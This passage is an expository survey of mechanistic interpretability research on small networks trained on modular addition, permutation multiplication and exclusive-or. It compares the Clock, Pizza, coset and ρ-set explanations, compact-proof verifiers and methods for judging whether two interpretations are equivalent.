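Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two bracketed sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group encodes the positions of a and b on their circles separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. The Clock would instead give a single circle on which all pairs with the same sum coincide.

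Model B is the best-known example of a Clock, yet in the frequency group that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, two dimensions held more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. The group's total activation was strongest when a and b were close on the circle and weakened as they moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, the points formed a torus instead.

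They then compared four designs across many seeds: MLPs that add the embeddings, MLPs that concatenate them, and transformers with constant and with ordinary attention. The main text gives the total as 703 networks, but an appendix gives 703 of each design, which would make 2,812. For every neuron they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which lies on the diagonal a = b when the neuron's shifts are equal. They compared the distributions of these pairs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. By this measure the two kinds of transformer were very close.

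They also counted the holes in each shape, using 100 seeds per model and one to three layers. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior. In the first layer, the MLPs that add embeddings and both kinds of transformer mostly had discs. In later layers, these models had discs or circles, and the two kinds of transformer were nearly identical. The method has trouble detecting small holes, and every apparent disc in the logits that the team checked by hand had a hole the method had missed.

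Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate shapes. The first half of that claim adds little, because the pairs (a, b) form a torus, the answers form a circle, and modular addition is the map between them, so any network that adds correctly approximates it. Their substantive finding is that both kinds of transformer have a disc as their intermediate shape.

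### The differences that remain

The same paper also recomputed the two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to separate Clocks from Pizzas. The designs differed more on these measures, and the table gives the discrepancies.

| Designs compared | Inputs that activate neurons most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
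| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

Gradient symmetricity is high when a network responds in the same way to small changes in either embedding. On this measure, the two kinds of transformer are more than half as far apart as the two kinds of MLP. Some individual networks' scores overlap, so neither measure always identifies the design. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also infer from these distances that neither kind of transformer is performing vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that both have the vector-addition disc in their first layer.

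The results can be compatible because they describe different things. The disc shows where the 3,481 actual inputs end up when they reach the MLP. Gradient symmetricity measures the effect of a small change in an embedding through the whole network, including the attention pattern, which can respond to a and b separately. The paper reports one such effect in the transformers with ordinary attention, where a few first-layer neurons carry a wave in a + b in addition to the usual two. Producing that wave requires the multiplication that defines the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak extra nonlinearity.

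Another problem is that this compares designs instead of algorithms. Zhong and colleagues had already found Pizzas among networks with ordinary attention, using different training settings. A population of ordinary-attention networks could therefore resemble the constant-attention population simply because it contains many Pizzas. The disc in Model B is better evidence against the Clock, since Zhong and colleagues had classified that network as a Clock, but it comes from one frequency group in one network.

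### Algorithm or implementation

McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two implementations of the same graph-search algorithm, breadth-first search, one using a queue and the other a linked list. The case for this reading is good. Model B lacks the circle that the Clock description requires at the MLP's input, so the textbook contrast overstates how much the two example networks differ. The shared description also covers networks that the Clock and Pizza labels left out. Zhong and colleagues could not explain most of the embeddings that did not form circles. McCracken and colleagues reproduced such non-circular, looping curves in a network trained modulo 91 by plotting two axes with different frequencies, while axes with the same frequency gave circles.

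The case for two algorithms rests on the effects of interventions. Unlike two versions of breadth-first search, which visit the points in the same order, the exact Clock and the exact Pizza assign different logits to the same input. Replacing one pair of numbers with another that has the same sum leaves the MLP's input unchanged in an exact Clock, but in an exact Pizza it moves the midpoint and changes the size of the logits. This is a difference in the steps of the computation, so it would be odd to call it an implementation detail. The contrast is weaker in the trained networks, since Models A and B both have discs, but the large gap in their gradient symmetricity still needs an explanation.

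The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry it out (the implementational level). In an appendix to the first paper, McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at the computational level. Read literally, that leaves room for the Clock and the Pizza to be different algorithms.

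Several descriptions can also be true of one network. In networks that add the two inputs' embeddings, He and colleagues found the same doubling of angles that Yip and colleagues had described as numerical integration, but described it as a majority vote in which the neurons' individual errors cancel. These descriptions are compatible because both describe the same sum over neurons.

### A definition of equivalent interpretations

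Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The formal definition has three parts. An interpretation is a small causal model (a set of variables with rules for computing each from the others) whose output matches the network's to within a stated error. An alignment assigns groups of the network's internal variables to the variables of the interpretation. An implementation is any setting of the network's internal functions for which some permitted alignment makes the interpretation fit. The distance between two interpretations is the largest gap between an implementation of either one and the nearest implementation of the other.

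Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on which variables the interpretation includes and which alignments the researcher permits. Sun and Toneva illustrate this with two extremes. If the interpretation is the full circuit and only one alignment is permitted, it has only one implementation. If the interpretation is just "input goes to output" and every alignment is permitted, every network that computes the function implements it. They argue that a definition with no fixed level of abstraction gives pathological results, so they speak of interpretations instead of algorithms.

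A procedure called Congruity samples the implementations of an interpretation, because nobody can list them all. For each of two networks, the researcher makes variants by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. The procedure then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness is measured by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time. If f is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is 1 − |2f − 1|, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when the variant is always closer.

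Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They generated 100 transformers of varying size from each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks built from the same procedure scored high. Pairs from different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. They also compared language models on a name-prediction task. Scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families, in line with earlier circuit studies. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

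Two networks can score high without sharing an interpretation. If the variants of a network differ from it as much as an unrelated network does, the comparisons also split evenly, which produces a high score. Sun and Toneva's bound allows for this failure. The choice of variants also affects the level of description, because Sun and Toneva state that the alterations a researcher permits determine which interpretations the procedure compares.

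They did not apply Congruity to modular addition, but their definition explains why the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza has lasted. If the interpretation's variables record only which approximate coset each frequency selects, Clocks and Pizzas belong to the same set of implementations. If the variables also include the point that attention passes to the MLP, an exact Clock and an exact Pizza belong to different sets, because input pairs with the same sum produce the same point in the Clock but not in the Pizza. Model B would fall outside the exact Clock's set, at least for the frequency group with the disc.

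Researchers therefore have to fix the variables that the explanations are about before evidence can favour one explanation over the other. Which variables they choose depends on what they want to predict. The account that the Clock and the Pizza share is enough to estimate that a network trained modulo 1,000 will use about seven frequencies, since ln 1,000 is 6.9. To predict which additions will fail after someone deletes all but one circle, they need to know whether the logits shrink as a and b move apart, which the shared account does not specify.

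## Multiplying permutations: three explanations of one small network

Addition modulo a prime is one of a family of tasks in which a network combines two members of a mathematical group. Three teams have given different explanations of how one small network does this for permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded that the network tracks membership of sets called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed, and measured how much of the network's accuracy each explanation could guarantee.

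### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. The notation 231 means the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product ab means applying b, then a. If a = 213, which swaps 1 and 2, and b = 132, which swaps 2 and 3, then ab is 231 but ba is 312, so the order matters. The six permutations of three objects form a group called S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5. Every member of a group has an inverse that undoes it.

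A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S3, the permutations 123 and 213 form a subgroup because both leave 3 in place, and so does any product of them. Multiplying each member of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset, which is a left coset if the fixed permutation is on the left and a right coset if it is on the right. A left coset of this subgroup contains the permutations that send 3 to the same place, and a right coset contains those that send the same number to 3.

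| Left coset | Members | Right coset | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 goes to 3 | 123, 213 | 3 goes to 3 | 123, 213 |
| 3 goes to 2 | 132, 312 | 2 goes to 3 | 132, 231 |
| 3 goes to 1 | 231, 321 | 1 goes to 3 | 312, 321 |

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their product. The simplest example for permutations is the permutation matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends j to i, and 0 everywhere else. The product of the matrices of a and b has a 1 in row i and column j exactly when b sends j to some number k and a sends that k to i. This is also when ab, which applies b and then a, sends j to i, so the product is the permutation matrix of ab.

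The 5 × 5 permutation matrices of S5 are partly redundant, because every permutation leaves a list of five equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller representations. S5 has seven irreducible representations. One assigns the number 1 to every permutation and so carries no information, and the other six have matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. For addition modulo a prime, the corresponding matrices are rotations, whose entries are the sines and cosines used in the Clock algorithm.

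### The network and its sign circuit

The network receives two permutations of five objects, a and b, and has to pick their product out of 120 candidates. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and all three teams trained on 40% of them. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its logit for a candidate c is

logit(c) = sum over the neurons of u(c) × ReLU(l(a) + r(b)).

For each neuron, l, r and u are lists of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. Wu and colleagues' networks also add a bias, a fixed number for each candidate. A full explanation has to include what the lists contain and why the sum is largest when c = ab.

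All three accounts agree on one part of the answer. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps needed is either always even or always odd. The sign of a permutation, written s, is +1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd. The sign of a product is the product of the signs. A network can compute it with two neurons:

| a | b | ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) | ReLU(s(b) − s(a)) | 1 minus both | Sign of ab |
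|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| even | odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| odd | even | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

If each neuron's output weight for c is −s(c) and the bias is s(c), the total is s(c) times the fifth column. This adds 1 to the logits of the 60 candidates with the right sign and subtracts 1 from the other 60.

Chughtai and colleagues found seven sign neurons in their main network. That network has no bias, so other neurons that fire when the signs agree serve the same purpose as a bias. Stander and colleagues found at least two sign neurons in every network they trained. The circuit is easy to understand because each permutation's sign is a single number. But it only narrows the candidates from 120 to 60, and the disagreement is about how the network chooses among those 60.

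### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network looks up the matrices of a and b in some representation, multiplies them to get the matrix of ab, and then compares the result with every candidate c. The comparison uses the character of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The character is the trace of the permutation's matrix in that representation, meaning the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ changes nothing, so its matrix is the identity and the character takes its largest possible value.

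In the standard representation, the character equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, a candidate that agrees with it on three objects scores 2, and a candidate that agrees on none scores −1.

Chughtai and colleagues offered four lines of evidence from their main network. They compared its logits with the characters of the six informative representations and found a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character, and zero with the rest. The two characters together explained 84.8% of the variance. Logits rebuilt from these two alone gave a test loss 70% lower than the network's own. The loss, which training reduces, is close to 0 if the network gives the right answer nearly all the probability and 4.79 if it spreads the probability evenly over 120 candidates.

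They also looked for the matrices in the weights. The input weights used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrix. The standard representation accounted for 93.0% of the weights' variance and the sign for almost all the rest.

The evidence from the hidden layer is more indirect. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation, and two never fired. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the standard matrix of ab from the activations almost exactly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But terms that depend on a or b alone accounted for 77% of the variance of the 119 standard neurons, and the matrix of ab accounted for only 11.3%.

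Ablations then showed that this small share was the part the network used. Deleting the directions that carry the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Deleting the directions for a or b alone left the loss unchanged.

These results are strong evidence that the hidden layer contains the matrix of ab and that the output depends on it, but they provide much less evidence about how the network computes it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes many products of an entry from a's matrix with an entry from b's, and ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication neuron by neuron only for the sign, and expected the network to do something similar for larger matrices.

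### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues split the universality hypothesis into two versions. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways end up with the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share general principles, but the features and circuits in any one network are partly arbitrary.

They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, including two for modular addition, with four seeds for each combination. In every case, matrices of some representation explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings, and the matrix of ab was always present in the MLP. They took this as support for weak universality.

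Fifty MLPs trained on S5, differing only in their seed, did not all learn the same representations. Most learned two, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned more. The two five-dimensional representations and the second four-dimensional one appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The order of learning also varied, although networks reliably learned the sign early. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters.

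This is good evidence against strong universality, since the training task and architecture were identical. Reverse engineering the main network would have revealed only two of the possible circuits. How well the results support weak universality depends on what counts as "the same algorithm", because the measurements show which matrices are present but don't examine the multiplication step.

### Tracking cosets

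Stander and colleagues began by plotting the input that one neuron receives from the left permutation. It took only a few distinct values, and permutations in the same coset of a 20-member subgroup shared a value. To check whether other neurons behaved this way, they defined coset concentration. For a function f on the group and a subgroup H,

C(f, H) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group).

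A score of 0 means that f is constant on every coset. Scores can exceed 1 because the numerator is a sum, not an average, and a function unrelated to a large subgroup scores roughly the number of cosets. The whole group has only one coset and scores exactly 1, so a score below 1 means that some smaller subgroup describes the neuron better than the whole group does. The search must exclude the subgroup containing only the identity, because its one-member cosets would give every function a score of 0.

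The first neuron's score for its 20-member subgroup was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. Stander and colleagues then trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the 720 permutations of six objects, and found each neuron's lowest score across all subgroups. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority scored below 10⁻⁶. In a typical network, the median score dropped from about 1 to almost zero as the network learned to generalise, so the pattern comes from learning, not from the search over many subgroups.

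A neuron built this way can test a single fact about the product, such as whether ab sends 5 to 1. The product does so only if the number to which b sends 5 is the same number that a sends to 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron turns each of these numbers into a value:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from a, if a sends this number to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
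| Input from b, if b sends 5 to this number | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose b sends 5 to 2, which contributes −2. If a sends 2 to 1, it contributes 2, the inputs cancel, and the product sends 5 to 1. If a leaves 1 in place, it contributes 4, and the neuron outputs 2. But if a sends 4 to 1, the total is −4, and the ReLU turns it into 0 even though the product does not send 5 to 1.

Of the 25 combinations in the table, five cancel, ten make the neuron fire, and ten give a negative total. If the neuron fires, ab does not send 5 to 1, but it can be silent whether or not ab does. A second neuron with all its signs reversed fires for the ten negative totals, so both neurons are silent only when ab sends 5 to 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each starting number and destination, and together they identify the product. The output weights turn the results into logits by favouring the candidates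 that a firing neuron has not ruled out.

Stander and colleagues ablated the neurons that scored 1 or more. This did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. When they ablated every neuron that scored 10⁻⁵ or more, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons and kept perfect accuracy. The neurons that follow cosets most exactly are therefore enough to solve the task in most networks.

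### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues examined whether cosets could also explain Chughtai and colleagues' four lines of evidence. They found the logit correlations and the ablations equally consistent with their own coset explanation. They could not replicate the other two. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings act as a lookup table of matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. They did see weights concentrate on particular representations, but attributed this to the cosets.

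The overlap follows from the definitions. In the standard representation, the character counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place. In the coset account, ab and c share one coset for each such object. The two counts are identical, so logits that rise with one must rise with the other. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version for other subgroups.

A similar argument applies to the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues read from the hidden layer. The permutation matrix of ab has a 1 in row i and column j exactly when ab sends j to i, and a pair of coset neurons tests whether it does. The matrix of ab can therefore be read from the activations of any network that performs all 25 tests, whether or not the network multiplied two matrices.

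Some of Stander and colleagues' observations do support the coset explanation. Output weights of neurons that test the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons with different subgroups of the same kind, such as the one that fixes 1 and the one that fixes 2, it was −0.2%. Such neurons often belong to the same representation, and the matrix account doesn't explain why they would divide up by coset. Chughtai and colleagues had also seen points cluster into cosets of a 12-member subgroup in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, but they were unsure whether the pattern meant anything.

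### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues regarded these observations as only correlational, so they tested the coset account with interventions. They changed parts of the 128 trained S5 networks and compared the results with the coset account's predictions. Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply.

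| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
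| Use absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The coset account explains the S5 results well. A coset neuron works because its two inputs cancel when they should. Flipping the sign of one input destroys the cancellation, but flipping both preserves it and swaps the roles of the two neurons in a pair. With the absolute value as the activation function, a single neuron fires on both sides of zero, which makes it a cleaner test. Noise with a positive mean is more harmful than noise with a negative mean because it makes neurons fire that should be inactive.

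Every change affected the modular addition networks in the same direction as the S5 networks. Only the directions are comparable, because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps and the starting losses are very different. But Stander and colleagues had used the directions as evidence. The coset account did predict the S5 results, but those results don't distinguish it from other explanations, since networks that cannot be using cosets produced them too.

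Some of the tests were almost certain to pass. Permutations do not commute, so swapping the two embeddings should ruin any S5 network. Even in modular addition, where order does not matter, the swap is ruinous because the network stores its two inputs differently. Stander and colleagues thought the absolute-value result especially telling because the matrix account does not predict it. But that account does not specify the ReLU step, so it does not predict the opposite either. In the sign circuit that Chughtai and colleagues wrote out, pairs of ReLU neurons already act as absolute values, and replacing ReLUs with absolute values would only strengthen the circuit.

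The modulo 53 networks are a null control for the coset account. With such a control, Stander and colleagues would have learned that their interventions test the more general claim that the network adds an input from a to an input from b and that the size of the total matters more than its sign.

### Vectors that permutations shuffle

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not explain how the neurons combine. Their account uses sets of vectors that each matrix in a representation only rearranges. They call these ρ-sets, after ρ (rho), the usual symbol for a representation. For example, the standard representation of S3 consists of the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle onto itself. Each matrix moves corners onto corners, so the three corners are a ρ-set. The standard representation of S5 has a similar set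 of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

In the networks Wu and colleagues examined, each neuron has one vector from a ρ-set for a and another for b. The permutation moves the vector to another place in the set, and the neuron's input is the position of the moved vector along a fixed direction. The vector can end up in only five places, so the input takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. The input is also a weighted sum of the entries of the permutation's matrix, so it belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it has both the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one Stander and colleagues noticed.

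Wu and colleagues add an account of how the neurons relate to each other. All neurons that use the same representation share one fixed direction, every pair of vectors from the set has a neuron, and the input weights determine the output weights.

For the standard representation of S5, their formula reduces to a simple scoring rule. Let q(1) to q(5) be the five positions along the fixed direction, which I take to be different from one another. Write b(j) for the number to which b sends j, and a⁻¹(k) for the number that a sends to k. The logit of a candidate c is then a constant minus the penalty

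sum over j of ReLU( q(a⁻¹(c(j))) − q(b(j)) ).

If c = ab, then a⁻¹(c(j)) equals b(j), so all five differences are 0 and there is no penalty. If c is wrong, the differences are not all 0, but they still sum to 0 because a⁻¹(c(j)) and b(j) each run through all five numbers once. At least one difference is therefore positive, so c gets a penalty and always loses to the right answer.

This argument depends on the shared direction. If each neuron had its own values of q, the differences would not have to sum to 0, and a wrong candidate might receive no penalty. Stander and colleagues' account allows this, since it requires only that inputs be constant on cosets and cancel for the right ones. Wu and colleagues object more generally that many choices of weights satisfy the coset description, including some that would perform badly, and that the description does not explain why the network learned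 a good one.

The formula also explains the absolute-value result. The differences sum to 0, so the linear half of the ReLU cancels, leaving only the absolute-value half. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value therefore doubles the logits. Because the network is already right, this makes it far more confident and lowers the loss.

The matrix account and the ρ-set account predict different logits for wrong answers. When q is 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and a and b are both the identity, the ρ-set formula gives a penalty of 2 to the candidate that swaps 1 and 2, and a penalty of 8 to the candidate that swaps 1 and 5. Both candidates agree with the right answer on three objects, so the character gives each a score of 2, and they also have the same sign. A consistent gap between the logits of such candidates would therefore favour the ρ-set formula over the matrix account.

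Wu and colleagues' account also bears on Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks learn some representations much more often than others, even when the matrices are the same size. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other four-dimensional representation needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, more than the network has, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

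Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by ρ-set size reproduces the order of how often networks learn them. The middle of that ranking is less certain, because Chughtai and colleagues describe three representations as learned about equally often, even though the circuits for these would need 36, 100 and 144 neurons. The network has only 128 neurons, so if the ρ-set account is right, networks that learned the representation needing 144 must have used an incomplete circuit.

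### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, which guarantee a lower bound on a network's accuracy with less computation than testing every input. Jason Gross, a member of the team, had introduced the method with other colleagues in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In that paper, they studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and found early evidence that understanding a network better gives shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, however the explanation was produced.

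A program called a verifier does the work. It receives the network's weights and an explanation written as data, such as a label for each neuron giving its representation and its vectors. It then goes through four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one.
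3. It computes an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in a way that would reduce that gap.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit. On those inputs the real network must be right, and their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the idealised margin on some input is 10. If the margin in the real logits can be at most 7 smaller, the correct answer still has the highest logit. If it could be up to 12 smaller, the verifier does not count the input as correct, even if the network answers it correctly.

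The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier never relies on unchecked claims about the real network, and a bad explanation can only lower the result. This rules out cheating by submitting the true accuracy as part of the explanation. Two extreme verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0%, which is a valid but useless lower bound for every network, and the other tests every input, which is exact but slow. An explanation is valuable to the extent that it lets the verifier get close to the exact accuracy in less time.

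The ρ-set explanation saves time in the second step. In the idealised network, the logit of c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which equals the identity when c is correct. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs, and the verifier can find it by running the idealised network once. The coset explanation saves time because a neuron that is constant on a coset needs checking on only one member. For a group with n members, both verifiers take time proportional to n² for each neuron, compared with n³ for testing every input.

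Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 with different starting weights and ran each verifier on all of them. The average results were:

| Verifier | Networks | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | all 100 | 100% |
| Cosets | all 100 | 0% |
| ρ-sets | all 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets | the 55 that fit the explanation | 91.7% |

The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for testing every input. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but few networks were near that average. It was close to 100% for about half of the 100 networks and 0% for most of the others. For 45 networks, it was at least 95%.

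Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that they commonly departed from the explanation in two ways. In some, the neurons of a representation did not share one direction. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with fewer terms, much as the neurons of a Pizza network approximate an integral.

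The figure of 91.7% excludes these 45 networks. This is less suspect than excluding failures after the fact would normally be, because the grounds for exclusion are properties of the weights that the verifier itself checks. The excluded networks also contributed little, since the remaining 55 alone account for 50.4% (55% of 91.7%). The account fits a smaller share of networks trained on other groups. By the same criteria, 48% of networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects, did not fit.

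All 100 S5 networks nevertheless had the neuron-level properties described by both earlier teams, so a researcher who measured only those properties would have concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm. The guarantees revealed differences in how the neurons combine, which weakens Chughtai and colleagues' argument for weak universality based on variance explained. The networks may share an algorithm in outline, but about half of Wu and colleagues' networks complete it in a way nobody has fully worked out.

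### What a failed guarantee means

Wu and colleagues say that a poor guarantee, such as the 0% for cosets, is not strong evidence against an explanation, although a tight one is strong evidence for it. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier requires judgement, and a different translation might have produced a better result. Where the coset account doesn't specify some property of the weights, the verifier has to assume the worst case, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

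To test the coset account fairly, they trained networks without a bias. The account does not cover the bias, which was large in practice and would have widened the limit on every input. The guaranteed accuracy was still 0%. They also proved that cosets are enough for perfect accuracy if the weights meet several further conditions, but the trained networks did not meet them closely. The idealised coset networks had a positive margin, but it was much smaller than their possible difference from the real networks.

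Wu and colleagues were similarly unable to obtain meaningful limits for their own explanation, ρ-sets, when they tried to extend its accuracy guarantees to the loss, which also reflects how confident the network is. If a failed guarantee refuted an explanation, this result would count against ρ-sets in the same networks where the accuracy guarantee is close to 100%.

The coset account correctly describes a property of the neurons, but it leaves too much unspecified for the network's accuracy to follow from it. The ρ-set account is more complete because it specifies enough for accuracy to follow in about half the networks.

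Compact proofs may be hard to apply to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies errors that follow no pattern as a key obstacle. The verifier has to assume the worst about each one, and the losses compound as they pass through the network. The paper suggests replacing the strict guarantee with an estimate for typical cases, which would give up the certainty that made these results persuasive.

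## Networks whose true mechanism can be checked

Compact proofs measure how much of a network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee, but nobody knew in advance which explanation of the permutation networks was right. Explanations are easier to check in two other kinds of network. Some networks are so small that a program can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass a given test. Others contain a mechanism that researchers specified. Both kinds can be used to test the criteria for choosing between explanations. If many incompatible explanations of a six-neuron network meet a criterion, or a wrong circuit scores higher on it than the known one, there is little reason to trust that criterion on a language model.

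### Searching from the circuit or from the algorithm

Méloux and colleagues used the exclusive-or networks described earlier, with six hidden neurons, to test two strategies used on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its neurons. In the algorithm-first strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables.

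The circuit-first search deleted everything outside a candidate circuit, ran the rest as its own network, and kept the circuit if it made no errors. It then tried to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each remaining neuron. A threshold divides each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and the neuron's gate has to produce these values from those of the neurons that feed into it.

The algorithm-first search uses activation patching. The researcher patches the activations that supposedly hold a variable, makes the same change to that variable in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree, and a score of 1 counts as perfect alignment. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model describes a more complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues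 (2025) use the theory to describe activation patching, circuit analysis and many other methods in the same terms.

### How many explanations pass

In one exclusive-or network, 85 circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect mappings between the algorithms' variables and the neurons. Another network of the same design had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations.

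One circuit in that other network shows where such numbers come from. A neuron in its first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes "neither" with a threshold of 0.321 and "not both" with a threshold of −0.003. A neighbouring neuron can also be read either way. In all 24 interpretations of the circuit that Méloux and colleagues list, one of these neurons computes "neither" and the other "not both", with 12 interpretations for each assignment. Each label merges two of the neuron's three activity levels, so part of the count comes from allowing only two values per neuron.

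The algorithm-first search on the same network was more selective. Méloux and colleagues listed all 56 ways to build exclusive-or from "and", "or" and "not" within a fixed depth, and only four fitted. All four combine "a and b" with "a or b", or the negations of these, and none uses "a without b", so the search favoured the or/and method over the "without" method. It did not identify a single formula for the or/and method, since two of the four differ only in negations and the other two add a redundant step. It also did not identify which neuron computes the "or", because two neurons each fit that role.

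Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. If two neurons hold the same value, both placements can be true, as in the earlier network where h1 and h2 each copied the input. Some of the thousands of rivals are therefore duplicates or paraphrases. The criteria are still inadequate, because you can't tell from a perfect score whether a rival is a paraphrase, a second copy or a different computation.

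When Méloux and colleagues widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

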